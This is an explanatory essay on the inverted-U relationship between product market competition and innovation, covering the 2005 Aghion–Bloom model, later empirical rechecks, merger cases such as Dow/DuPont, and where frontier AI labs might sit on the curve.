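# The inverted-U between competition and innovation, and what it implies for the AI race

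## The 2005 model of how competition raises and lowers innovation

The inverted-U is the claim that firms innovate more as competition in their industry increases, up to a point, and less beyond it. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (*Competition and Innovation*, 2005) found this pattern in the patents of British firms and built a mathematical model to explain it.

Competition here means product market competition, or how hard firms compete for the same customers. Economists often gauge it from profit margins, which are small where rivals compete hard. The Lerner index is the share of a price that remains after cost. Aghion and colleagues measure competition as one minus the industry's average Lerner index, so a value of 1 means prices only just cover costs.

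### The dispute before 2005

Economists had argued over the question for about sixty years. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter described the profits of a temporary monopoly as "prizes offered by capitalist society to the successful innovator". If imitators can enter a new field immediately, nobody earns those profits, and perhaps nobody opens up the field. He considered perfect competition, in which no firm has any power over its price, "not only impossible but inferior" as an ideal for industry.

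Kenneth Arrow reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1962 by asking what an innovator gives up. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it does not. Suppose a monopolist makes a profit of 60 a year and could make 100 with a better process, a gain of 40. A firm in a competitive industry, which makes no profit now, gains the full 100 if the new process is good enough to make the old one obsolete. The monopolist gains less because the new profits partly replace its existing ones, which economists call the replacement effect. Arrow's result requires that the monopolist faces no threat of entry and that the inventor has a perfect, permanent exclusive right to the invention.

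In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that has to compete with an outsider for the same invention, an argument Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) recount in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. If the outsider gets the invention, the market has two sellers, and two sellers together normally earn less than one. Suppose the monopolist makes 100 alone, and each firm makes 35 if there are two. The outsider will then pay up to 35 for the invention, while the monopolist will pay up to 65 to keep the outsider out. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that this depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can resell a patent. If firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race.

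Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible, at least for the purposes of competition policy. The subtraction above shows why. Schumpeter was concerned with profits after an innovation and Arrow with profits before it, and a firm weighs both. The standard growth models of the 1990s, including one by Aghion and Howitt themselves, included only Schumpeter's effect. In those models, outsiders with no existing profits made all the innovations, so competition could only discourage them. Empirical studies of the same decade tended to find that competition encouraged innovation. In the 2005 model, firms already in the market innovate, so competition can reduce profits both before and after an innovation.

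### Two firms, one step apart at most

The model economy has many industries, each with exactly two firms that sell identical goods. Consumers spend the same amount on every industry, normalized to 1. Technology improves in steps, each of which multiplies a firm's output per hour of labour by γ. If γ = 2, for example, each step halves the cost of production. The two firms can never be more than one step apart, so an industry is either neck-and-neck (also called level), with equal technology on both sides, or uneven, with a leader one step ahead of a laggard.

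A firm that innovates at an average rate of n successes per unit of time pays a research cost of n²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The laggard can also catch up by copying the leader, which happens at rate h even if it spends nothing on research. Its total rate of progress is its own research rate plus h.

In an uneven industry the leader sets its price at the laggard's cost, which is γ times its own. It takes the whole market and earns

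π₁ = 1 − 1/γ

while the laggard earns zero. In a level industry everything depends on whether the two firms collude. If they collude fully, each earns half of π₁; if they undercut each other without restraint, each earns nothing. The authors summarise this in a single number, Δ, such that a level firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁. Δ runs from 1/2 under full collusion to 1 under none, and it is the model's measure of competition. A rise in Δ leaves the number of firms at two and the leader's profit at π₁. All it does directly is make a tie less pleasant.

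Now consider a level firm deciding how much research to do. Getting ahead would raise its profit from (1 − Δ)π₁ to π₁, a gain of Δπ₁. The firm adds research until the cost of a little more equals the value of a success. With a cost of n²/2 that marginal cost is simply n, so the research rate equals the long-run value of being the leader minus the long-run value of being level. When firms do not discount future profits, putting this condition into the equations that value each position gives n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁, and hence

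n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

where n₀ is the research rate of each level firm. It rises with Δ. This is the escape-competition effect: competition cuts what level rivals earn now, so each gains more by getting ahead. It is Arrow's point, moved from a monopoly to a tied pair. A high h works the other way, since a lead that a rival can soon copy is worth less.

The same reasoning for the laggard gives

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

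which falls as n₀ rises, and therefore falls as Δ rises. This is the Schumpeterian effect: competition cuts what a laggard would earn after catching up, so it tries less hard. At Δ = 1 drawing level brings no profit whatever. The laggard still does some research even then, because it can only take the lead from a level position.

These two formulas are the first of the paper's five propositions. They assume no discounting, but simulations in the paper show that its results also hold when firms discount.

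### How the two effects add up

Competition speeds up research in level industries and slows it in uneven ones. Total research therefore depends on how many industries of each type there are, which competition also changes. Ties break sooner because level firms try harder, and gaps last longer because laggards try less. Both changes reduce the share of industries that are level at any moment, which is known as the composition effect.

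In the long run as many industries must leave the level state as return to it, which fixes the shares. Total innovation is then

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The formula describes a two-step cycle that every industry repeats. First, one of two level firms pulls ahead, which takes an average time of 1/(2n₀). Then the laggard draws level, which takes an average of 1/(n₋₁ + h). Total innovation is 2 divided by the sum of these two times. More competition shortens the first step and lengthens the second.

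The innovation rate I includes catching up, even when the laggard merely copies. Each catch-up follows exactly one advance by a leader, so the best technology in the economy improves at half the rate I, whatever the level of competition. Including catch-ups therefore doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Aghion and colleagues give no numerical example, so the arithmetic below applies their formulas to illustrative numbers. It uses γ = 2, which makes the leader's profit 0.5, and a catch-up rate of 0.283.

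| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's research (n₀) | Laggard's research (n₋₁) | Total innovation (I) | Share of industries neck-and-neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (full collusion) | 0.479 | 0.383 | 0.785 | 41% |
| about 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.317 | 0.800 | 33% |
| 1.00 (no collusion) | 0.756 | 0.246 | 0.784 | 26% |

The curve has a hump, but it is only about 2 percent high because two effects almost cancel. Moving from full collusion to none shortens the average wait for a tie to break from 1.04 to 0.66 units of time, but lengthens the average wait for the laggard to catch up from 1.50 to 1.89.

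Different numbers would not make the hump much taller. The square root of π₁ factors out of every formula, so the shape of the curve depends only on the ratio h/√π₁. In the example that ratio is 0.40, which makes the two ends of the curve nearly equal in height. Other ratios give a lopsided hump or none, but when there is a hump, innovation rises by at most about 10 percent before the peak and falls by at most about 6 percent after it. The model shows that sensible behaviour by firms can produce an inverted-U, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect, and the 2005 paper fits a far taller hump to British patents.

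### The hump is one case of three

The paper's second proposition, which contains the inverted-U, is more conditional than its reputation suggests. The hump appears only if h/√π₁ lies between about 0.195 and 0.66. (The authors state these bounds as inequalities; the decimals come from solving them.)

Below that range, copying is slow, so laggards stay behind for a long time and uneven industries are common. More competition then lowers innovation throughout. With γ = 2 and no copying, total innovation falls from 0.758 under full collusion to 0.686 under none. Above the range, copying is fast, firms are often level, and more competition raises innovation throughout. At a catch-up rate of 0.6, total innovation rises from 0.752 to 0.888. Both changes are much larger than the hump in the table. The proof shows that each of the three cases holds for some parameter values, but the theory gives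 no reason to expect the inverted-U over the other two.

Inside the range, faster copying makes the peak higher and moves it toward stronger competition. With γ = 2, the peak is at Δ of about 0.58 when the catch-up rate is 0.2 and about 0.88 when it is 0.4. Industries with a high catch-up rate are neck-and-neck more of the time, so the 2005 paper describes more neck-and-neck industries as having a higher peak, at a stronger level of competition.

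When innovation is at an interior peak, two thirds of industries have a leader and a laggard, so it is wrong to summarize the model as "innovation peaks when rivals are level". At that peak, a level firm's research rate exactly equals the laggard's total rate of catching up (both are 0.600 in the example). The steady-state condition then makes the neck-and-neck share exactly one third, for any γ and h that produce a hump.

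According to the model's formulas, a little more competition raises total innovation if more than a third of industries are neck-and-neck, and lowers it if fewer are. The 2005 paper's verbal explanation can mislead. It says that when competition is weak, an industry "will spend most of the time in the leveled state", meaning neck-and-neck, but in the example the figure is 41 percent even under full collusion. A majority of industries can be level only if h/√π₁ exceeds about 0.64, which is the very top of the range that gives a hump.

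### Intense competition is not the same as close rivals

The misstatement confuses how hard firms compete with how close their technologies are. The paper's fourth proposition is that as Δ, the intensity of competition in the model, rises, the share of level industries falls and the average technological gap widens. Two firms with identical technology may be colluding. An industry where level firms compete fiercely usually has a clear leader, because one firm has innovated to escape that competition.

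Average margins can be a misleading measure of competition, because a leader earns a high margin however fiercely the firms would compete if they were level. An economist might therefore mistake an industry where one firm has pulled ahead for one without competition. For Δ above 3/4, uneven industries have a higher average Lerner index than level ones. Aghion and colleagues prove that, in their model, one minus the average Lerner index across the whole economy always rises with Δ, so it still ranks levels of competition correctly. In the example it rises from 0.65 to 0.81. The proof applies only to their model. Griffith and Van Reenen caution that margins, concentration and the number of firms all result from deeper causes, such as barriers to entry and how readily customers switch between products, and innovation can change those causes too.

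### What the model assumes, and what happens when others relax it

The two effects, the shifting mix of industries and the three possible shapes all follow from the set-up, but the idleness of leaders is built into the model. If a leader takes a further step, the laggard automatically acquires the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. The leader would gain nothing, so it does no research. This is a strange feature in a theory of innovation, and it has a large effect on the results, because competition can then affect research in an uneven industry only by discouraging the laggard.

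The assumption makes the model tractable. A 2001 model by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers let the gap grow without limit, but it yielded no explicit formulas, so they could not prove that an inverted-U exists.

Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, call the 2005 assumptions "severe". Besides the idle leader, they point out that the model allows only two firms, which sell identical goods, and no entry. They also repeat Gilbert's question of why a laggard must catch up with the best technology before it can surpass it.

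Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, modified the model after finding a mildly negative relationship in American data. His version allows technology gaps of more than one step between firms. It can produce either an inverted-U or a curve that falls throughout, depending on how neck-and-neck industries are to begin with. This fits the original model, in which economies with less neck-and-neck industries sit further down the falling side. Griffith and Van Reenen say the extended model also permits a rising curve, so the same theory can fit almost any sign an economist finds in the data.

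In the 2005 model, a laggard can earn zero forever without going out of business. *Competition and innovation with selective exit* (Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis-Llopis, 2017) adds the threat that inefficient firms must leave the market when competition intensifies. Laggards then have a stronger reason to innovate as competition increases, because they need to survive, and this offsets the Schumpeterian effect. The resulting relationship between competition and innovation is either positive or an inverted-U. The working paper for the 2005 model, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002), included a similar prediction that firms under heavier debt pressure may innovate more, especially where competition is weak.

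Other models produce an inverted-U without leaders and laggards. Delbono and Lambertini credit Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz with first hinting at the shape in a 1976 model, although Aghion and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing model that predicted it. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship*, a 2018 working paper, derives the curve from credit markets. When competition is low and innovation is very profitable, untalented imitators are eager to pass for talented innovators, so the talented ones struggle to borrow.

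The 2005 model holds the number of firms at two, so the extension most relevant to arguments about mergers is one that varies that number. In Delbono and Lambertini's model, any number of initially identical firms race for a single patent that lowers production costs, and the losers stay in the market. Their simulations again produce three shapes. If research is unproductive or firms are impatient, total research spending is highest under monopoly and falls with every firm added. If research is productive and firms are patient, spending follows an inverted-U in the number of firms when the cost reduction is small, but keeps rising as firms are added when the reduction is nearly large enough to drive the losers out.

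## What the data show, from British patents to later tests

In theory, innovation can rise, fall or do both as competition increases, so only data can show which shape is common. The 2005 paper used data on British companies. Economists have since reanalysed the same data and run similar tests elsewhere, with mixed results.

### The British estimates

Aghion and colleagues followed 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They took every firm whose name began with A to L, added all firms with large research budgets, and dropped those with missing data or large mergers. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of American patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin of all listed firms in the industry, after deducting an estimated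 cost of capital. This gave 354 observations, each for one industry in one year.

Margins were thin. The median was 5 percent. Makers of office and computing machinery had the highest, 13 percent in 1973, and makers of motor vehicles had the lowest, under 1 percent in 1982. The competition measure, c, therefore only varies between 0.87 and 0.99. The authors' preferred estimate is

log(expected patents) = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry term + year term

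The industry term controls for lasting differences between industries, since some industries patent far more than others regardless of their margins. The curve therefore reflects how patenting changes within an industry as its margins change.

These coefficients put the peak at c = 0.947, a margin of about 5 percent. The paper does not give the height of the hump, but the coefficients imply that predicted patenting at the peak is about 3.4 times its level at c = 0.87 and 1.5 times its level at c = 0.99. In the model, by contrast, innovation rises by at most about 10 percent before the peak. Much of the difference comes from rare, extreme values of c. The standard deviation of c is 0.023, and predicted patenting is only about 10 percent below its peak at one standard deviation to either side.

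A straight line fitted to the same data would slope upward, as in the British studies of the 1990s, so the 2005 result qualifies their finding but does not contradict it.

The estimates could still have cause and effect reversed. A firm that innovates successfully may earn a high margin afterwards, which makes its industry look less competitive. Economists address this with an instrument, meaning something that changes competition and affects innovation only through that change. Aghion and colleagues used three sets of British policy changes: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market programme of 1988, and rulings by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition authority. These affected industries in different years. They predicted each industry's competition from the instruments, then added the variation left unexplained to the patent equation as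 a control. The coefficients hardly changed, at 385.13 and −204.83.

That stability is reassuring only if the instruments affect innovation solely through competition. Privatisation may change how much research a firm does by giving it new managers and owners, even if its rivals stay the same. The instruments also include data on the same industries in the United States and France, including their productivity. A technical advance that raises productivity in America could easily prompt patents in Britain too, even if competition there doesn't change. Correa (2011), in the thesis *Innovation & competition in a memory process*, tested the instruments and concluded that they also influence innovation in other ways.

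Aghion and colleagues tested two further predictions of the model. The average productivity gap between an industry's best firm and the others was wider where competition was stronger, as predicted. The inverted U was also steeper in neck-and-neck industries, although the two terms that capture this difference are statistically significant only when tested together.

The 2005 paper also found an inverted-U when it measured innovation by spending on research and development (R&D) instead of patents, but the coefficients were not statistically significant. The sample was much smaller because British firms did not have to report R&D spending before 1990. Griffith and Van Reenen later listed R&D among the alternative measures that confirm the inverted-U, which overstates what the 2005 paper found.

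### Rechecks of the same data

After Aghion and Howitt won the Nobel prize in economics in October 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman looked again at the paper in a post titled *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (Gelman, 2025). He suspected that the method had created the hump. A quadratic curve always turns somewhere, so if patenting rises with competition and then levels off, the best-fitting quadratic may turn downward even though the data never do. A commenter on the post noted that a quadratic fitted to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100 peaks at about 82, even though the logarithms always increase. Gelman also noticed that the curve in the paper's main graph runs well below the data points at the highest levels of competition.

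Gelman (2025) reanalyzed the data from Bloom's website in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*. He traced the graph's poor fit to the industry adjustments, which affect the curve but not the plotted points. But he also found that the paper overstated the precision of its estimates. It used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of patent counts equals their average, whereas in these data the average is 6.7 and the variance is 71. When he allowed for this in a model without industry terms, the standard error on the squared term rose from 29 to 95, and the inverted U was no longer statistically significant. With industry terms, the inverted U remained, but the squared term was two to four standard errors from zero, depending on the model, compared with the more than five implied by the paper's own figures.

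Gelman then replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. Each line could slope either way, so the fitted curve could level off without falling. Yet the line on the right sloped downward in all 4,000 of his simulated draws. Gelman put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 percent in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), a short report he submitted to a journal.

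This answers his original objection, but it assumes, as he and the 2005 authors do, that every industry has a curve of the same shape. Gelman thought nobody would find the hump by fitting each industry separately, because the data are too sparse. Aghion and colleagues had reported "part or all of an inverted-U" in each of their four most innovative industries, but this is a weak test, since a curve that only rises is also part of an inverted-U. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with their own theory, in which the shape depends on how easily laggards catch up.

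Gelman remained sceptical of patents as a measure of innovation, partly because the furniture industry seemed to have so many, but he had almost certainly mislabelled that industry. He took the industry names from lists he found online, which match the American classification. The 2005 paper mentions office machinery and motor vehicles, which fits the British classification of 1980, where the code he read as furniture stands for chemicals. Correcting the label removes one reason for distrusting the data but does not change his curves, which use only the code numbers. His other concerns stand. Few observations lie at very high levels of competition, and the main estimates compare patents with margins in the same year, although research takes time. The 2005 paper does report a hump in five-year averages, using 67 observations.

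*Innovation and competition* (Correa, 2012) reports a more damaging result, a break in the same data in the early 1980s. More competition went with more innovation between 1973 and 1982, but the two were unrelated between 1983 and 1994. Neither period shows an inverted-U, so the hump may come from pooling two periods in which the relationship differed.

In *Innovation and Competition in a Memory Process*, an earlier version of the paper, Correa (2010) pointed out a plausible cause of the change: the United States set up a specialised appeals court for patents in October 1982. Other scholars have argued that the court made patents easier to obtain and lowered their quality. Since the British study counts American patents, this could have changed what a patent measured halfway through the sample. Splitting 354 observations in two also makes any pattern harder to detect, so the lack of a relationship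 after 1982 is weaker evidence than the positive relationship before it. Gelman's reanalysis does not settle whether the relationship changed, because it adjusts for the average level of patenting in each year but fits one curve to the whole period. Griffith and Van Reenen mention Correa's finding in a footnote but do not rebut it.

### American industries

Far more data are available for the United States, but studies there differ even on the direction of the effect. Hashmi extended the model to allow larger technology gaps and used exchange rates as an instrument for competition, since a stronger dollar exposes American manufacturers to cheaper foreign rivals. The article, published in 2013, reports that innovation falls slightly as competition increases.

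Hashmi's 2011 draft had reported the opposite, "strong evidence for a positive relationship" between competition and innovation. It covered 7,789 listed manufacturers in 116 industries from 1976 to 2001, with 2,756 observations, and used several measures of foreign competition as instruments. The explanation also changed. The draft described American industries as more neck-and-neck than British ones, which would put them on the rising side of the curve, but its summary figures show the same average technology gap, 0.49, in both countries. The article described British industries as the more neck-and-neck.

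Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition and Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing, over more than two decades, and found that technology progressed faster in more competitive industries. The result held for both patents and productivity growth, and across several measures of market power.

The British peak also doesn't transfer to America. In Hashmi's draft, c averages 0.76, a margin of 24 percent, and varies about five times as much as in Britain. On the British curve, almost all those industries would be far to the left of the peak, where more competition should mean more innovation. Some of the difference may come from how the two studies calculate margins, but that too is a reason not to treat a 5 percent margin as a general optimum.

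### Other countries and other measures

Results from other countries are also divided. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies of Dutch, Swiss, French and South African data as supporting the inverted-U, and Swedish and Japanese studies among those that question it. Beneito and colleagues found a positive relationship between competition and innovation in Spain. Because the countries differ in their industries and the researchers in their methods, counting the studies on each side does little to explain why the curve appears in some countries and not others.

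*Competition and Innovation Revisited* (Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, 2025) comes closer to the mechanism in the model by studying drug development. The American drug regulator sometimes designates an experimental drug a "breakthrough therapy", which suddenly puts its developer ahead of rivals working on the same disease. The study uses these designations to observe how rivals respond when a market stops being level. Their innovation generally followed an inverted-U and was strongest in markets that had been moderately competitive beforehand. Because the study follows individual projects, it avoids averaging together firms in very different positions, which is a weakness of the 2005 data. However, it measures how rivals respond to one kind of event, not an industry's total innovation.

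*An empirical model of fleet modernization* (Oliveira, Caliari and Narcizo, 2020) found an inverted-U among Brazilian airlines over two decades, with airlines introducing new types of aircraft fastest at intermediate levels of market concentration. But the airlines were buying technology that Boeing, Airbus and others had invented, and any rival could order the same planes. The study therefore extends the pattern to the adoption of new technology, but is only indirect evidence about research.

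### Chinese imports

The growth of Chinese exports gave economists something closer to an experiment, because decisions in Beijing and at the World Trade Organization exposed Western manufacturers to new competition. Griffith and Van Reenen describe two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) examined 12 European countries from the mid-1990s. Firms that faced more Chinese competition cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. The results were the same for the competition that followed the removal of import quotas alone, after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Shu (2020) found that Chinese imports reduced patenting in the United States.

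The studies' different instruments don't seem to explain the disagreement. When Bloom and other co-authors applied the American method to European data in 2021, the effect was still positive. Both teams suggested that the inverted-U might explain the difference. If European markets were less competitive in the 1990s, because of heavier regulation and national barriers, Chinese imports would have moved them up the rising side of the curve. American markets, already more competitive, would have moved down the falling side.

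This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the two results do not test it. A test would require evidence on where each economy stood before the imports arrived, and the available data on margins offer it little support. In a draft, Hashmi found that American industries had higher margins than British ones and concluded that they were less competitive by this measure. Griffith and Van Reenen say that the explanation "chimes" with Hashmi's results, but Hashmi attributed the difference between the countries to technology gaps, which are separate from competition in the model.

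### Studies of single industries

Some economists study a single industry in detail to avoid comparing unlike ones. They build a model of how its firms set prices and invest in research, fit it to the industry's history, and simulate what would have happened with more or fewer firms. The results depend on each model's assumptions, and they cover the effect of changing the number of firms, not of making a fixed number compete harder.

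Igami and Uetake (2020) studied makers of hard disk drives from 1996 to 2016, as mergers reduced their number to three worldwide. Griffith and Van Reenen report that in the study's simulations, innovation increases when a second firm joins a monopolist and again when a third arrives. Beyond three firms, the effect varies with no clear direction, so the curve looks more like a rise to a plateau than a hump. Gelman had suspected the same pattern in the British data before his reanalysis found a decline after the rise.

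Microprocessors are an exception. Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4 percent more without its smaller rival, AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist competes mainly with the chips it has already sold and must improve its product to sell more. Buyers were still better off with AMD in the market because prices were lower.

Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck (2014) found that when a new firm enters the global car industry, existing carmakers innovate less, but total innovation rises because the newcomer innovates too. An economist who looked only at established firms would conclude that competition reduces innovation. The British sample consists of firms already listed on the stock exchange, so it could miss some of what newcomers contribute.

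### Break-ups and cartels

Antitrust cases provide another kind of evidence, because a court or government changes competition directly. Griffith and Van Reenen call this evidence thin and cite two studies that point in opposite directions.

Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T into regional companies, the "Baby Bells". This fits the rising side of the curve, but it is a single case involving a monopolist that controlled most of a national network.

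Kang (2020) examined every cartel the United States had prosecuted and found more innovation while the cartels operated than after they were suppressed. Cartels are the closest real counterpart to the model's measure of competition, and the finding is consistent with the model if laggards in those industries catch up slowly. Kang instead argues that the extra profits gave firms research money they could not easily borrow. Schumpeter had made a similar argument about finance, which the 2005 model omits. If Kang is right, better access to credit could support the same research without the higher prices.

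### How well the curve has held up

In a 2021 review of this literature, Griffith and Van Reenen judged that the inverted-U "has held up reasonably well", although on average the relationship "tends to be more positive than negative". They are not neutral observers, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper and Van Reenen co-wrote both the European study of Chinese imports and some of the earlier British work that found a positive effect. But they do list the contrary studies, and their second judgment supports the case for market power less than the curve's reputation might suggest.

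Griffith and Van Reenen's verdict is fair if it means that competition can raise or lower innovation depending on the industry, but too generous if it means that a typical industry has a peak and that economists know roughly where it is. The rising side of the curve has better support, from the first half of the British sample, several national studies, the car and disk-drive industries, and the break-up of AT&T. The falling side appears in the pooled British data, Hashmi's published results and American firms' response to Chinese imports, but Correa's split sample and the disk-drive study show no clear decline. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude from the single-industry studies that adding firms to a monopoly seems to increase innovation and that the gains eventually flatten out. They consider it unclear at what point, if any, the gains reverse.

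## Market power among AI companies and the case for antitrust action

Griffith and Van Reenen see no reason in the inverted-U to go easy on firms with market power. A company that wants to buy a rival could argue from the curve's falling side that too much competition discourages research, so a merger might encourage it. Griffith and Van Reenen reject this as a general defence. They argue that, at most, an authority should weigh lost research against lower prices where competition is already very strong.

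According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, argues that the mergers the Commission formally objects to tend to be in markets that already have little competition. Those markets usually lie on the rising side of the inverted U, so weakening competition there would reduce innovation. The British estimates support Kühn because they put the peak at a margin of about 5 percent, with every market above that margin on the rising side. But the same peak did not appear in American industries.

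### The curve before the European Commission

The chemical companies Dow and DuPont were two of only five companies worldwide that handled every stage of pesticide development, from discovering molecules to selling the product. When they sought permission to merge, they cited the inverted-U as evidence that less competition can increase innovation, according to ICLG (2018), a guide to merger law. The European Commission replied that the curve came from a very specific theoretical model that does not apply to mergers.

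In the 2005 inverted-U model, the two firms decide separately how much research to do, however closely they collude on price. Merging them would create a monopoly, which the model does not cover. A merger also puts both research programmes under a single company, which has less to gain from an innovation that displaces its existing profits. This is Arrow's replacement effect, and it applies wherever the industry sits on the curve.

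The Commission also had more direct evidence, since Dow and DuPont had told investors that they would cut overlapping research. Past mergers looked discouraging too. The number of companies searching for new pesticides in Europe and the United States fell from 51 in 1960 to six in 2010, and research spending fell as a share of revenue. ICLG's contributors found the companies' documents convincing but not the history, because stricter regulation had made new pesticides more expensive to develop. The US Department of Justice examined the same merger and did not find that it would harm innovation in the American market.

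The European Commission approved the merger on 27 March 2017, according to its later decision in *Case M.8435* (2017), although Griffith and Van Reenen write that it blocked the deal. As a condition of approval, DuPont had to sell most of its weedkiller and insecticide business and its pesticide research organisation. The buyer, FMC, had stopped looking for new active ingredients about ten years earlier, and the purchase brought the number of fully integrated companies back to five.

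Companies may soon find the Commission more receptive. Its draft merger guidelines, which were open for consultation until June 2026, say that scale and innovation "can benefit from a degree of consolidation", as quoted in Mondaq's *A new era for EU merger control*. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, an assessment of the draft, argues that authorities need to consider not only how many firms an industry has, but also how they invest, enter and exit, and whether there are leaders and laggards. Technology gaps are also central to the 2005 theory, but they are hard to measure. In *Restraints on Innovation*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) thinks antitrust cases focus mostly on prices because of measurement problems, even though restraints on innovation probably do more harm.

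### Aghion on AI

Aghion applied these ideas to AI as early as 2017, in a paper with Jones and Jones on AI and economic growth. They considered what would happen if AI made it easier for firms to copy each other's technology. A firm expects less profit from inventing a product if rivals will soon copy it. If some steps in research still need people, the firm may then hire fewer researchers. In the paper's appendix, they describe how AI could slow or even end growth in this way.

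They also apply the inverted-U directly to copying. Where copying is rare, a little more of it may push firms to innovate to stay ahead of their imitators, but very fast copying discourages firms from innovating.

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Aghion estimated that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade: 0.68 from automating the production of goods and services, and at least 0.4 from helping people find new ideas. He said that the gain depends partly on competition policy (Chen 2026, *Nobel laureate Aghion: AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.08 percentage points*). He compared AI with the American information technology boom of 1996 to 2005, when productivity rose quickly and a few "superstar" firms grew large. But fewer new firms entered from about 2000, and productivity growth later slowed. Successful innovators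 can use their position to keep out the next ones, and Aghion considers the upstream part of the AI industry already fairly concentrated.

This argument does not rely on the inverted-U, and the 2005 model could not support it because it assumes that no new companies can enter an industry. The American history offers some support for the argument, but productivity growth might have slowed anyway once companies had put the new technology to its most valuable uses.

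In Europe, Aghion has mostly called for more competitors. He urged the EU to encourage new AI companies and relax its limits on state aid (Euronews, *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says*, 2026). He also belongs to a group that wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say…*, 2026).

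### The dispute over firm size

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) makes a fuller case for intervention. Corrigan, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, advises policymakers to take the inverted-U into account but does not estimate where AI lies on the curve. Corrigan argues instead that large firms spend more on research but tend to improve existing products, while small ones have more reason to replace them. If every large company builds similar models, the industry may also miss a different approach. Corrigan suggests that with more variety, a competitor like the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have emerged in the United States.

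Corrigan's main historical example is AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs. The laboratory's work led to the semiconductor and the solar cell, which supports Schumpeter. But AT&T kept some inventions off the market, including the answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made it license all its patents, more than 7,800, without charge. Later inventions that built on these patents increased by 15 percent in fields outside telecommunications. Other companies could use much of AT&T's research only after the government intervened, which gives some support to the case for antitrust action.

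Jamison (2026) takes the opposite view in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. The article never mentions the inverted-U. Following Schumpeter, Jamison argues that innovation determines the structure of a market, so counting firms gets cause and effect backwards. As evidence, Jamison cites mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing, where research spending or innovation often rose after companies merged. Technology that a big platform acquired often became more widely used, and start-ups innovated more in the hope that a platform would buy them. Jamison concludes that regulators who want to block a merger should have to prove it would do harm.

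Other economists read the evidence on mergers differently. Haucap and Stiebale reviewed studies of mergers between competitors and found that the "vast majority" report large negative effects on innovation. Jamison mentions some negative results but says they disappear, at least for drug companies, once researchers account for why firms choose to merge. That concern is legitimate, but it applies equally to the favourable results, since a company may buy a rival because it already plans to expand its research. Hard drives are also an awkward example, because Igami and Uetake found gains from having a second and third firm in that industry.

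Jamison's evidence also doesn't establish the claim in the article's title. A company can become large by building better products, and it can buy a competitor without making better use of that competitor's research. Evidence that some mergers help would justify examining each one, but it would not show that AI progresses faster because its leading firms are big.

The economics of AI favour large firms, at least in part. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that developers must pay for computing power, data and skilled staff before they sell anything. If a model costs $1 billion to train, for example, that is $100 per user with 10 million users but only $10 per user with 100 million. The same model can also serve many purposes, from writing software to answering customers. Korinek and Vipra worry that one company could come to dominate the market, or that firms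 controlling essential inputs could favour their own models.

Yet the market became less concentrated while they were writing. In September 2023 they said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 labs had better models than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. It had enough money to enter despite the high costs, but few competitors do.

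### Where frontier labs would sit on the curve

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Whether they are on the rising or falling side of the inverted-U depends on how an economist measures competition.

The small technological gap between the leading AI companies suggests that they are on the rising side of the inverted-U, where more competition increases innovation. Korinek and Vipra used a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model had a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-placed one, so the leaders were nearly neck-and-neck. In the 2005 inverted-U model, a little more competition raises innovation if industries are neck-and-neck more than a third of the time. OpenAI also behaved roughly as the escape-competition effect predicts, repeatedly releasing an update soon after a rival took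 first place. But it may have had those updates ready and chosen when to release them.

Prices suggest that the AI market is on the falling side of the inverted U, where more competition reduces innovation. Korinek and Vipra report that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which is close to the extreme case in which rivals undercut each other until no profit remains. That would put one minus the Lerner index near 1, past the British curve's peak at 0.947. Read literally, the British curve would then support Jamison's position over Corrigan's, although only Corrigan cites it.

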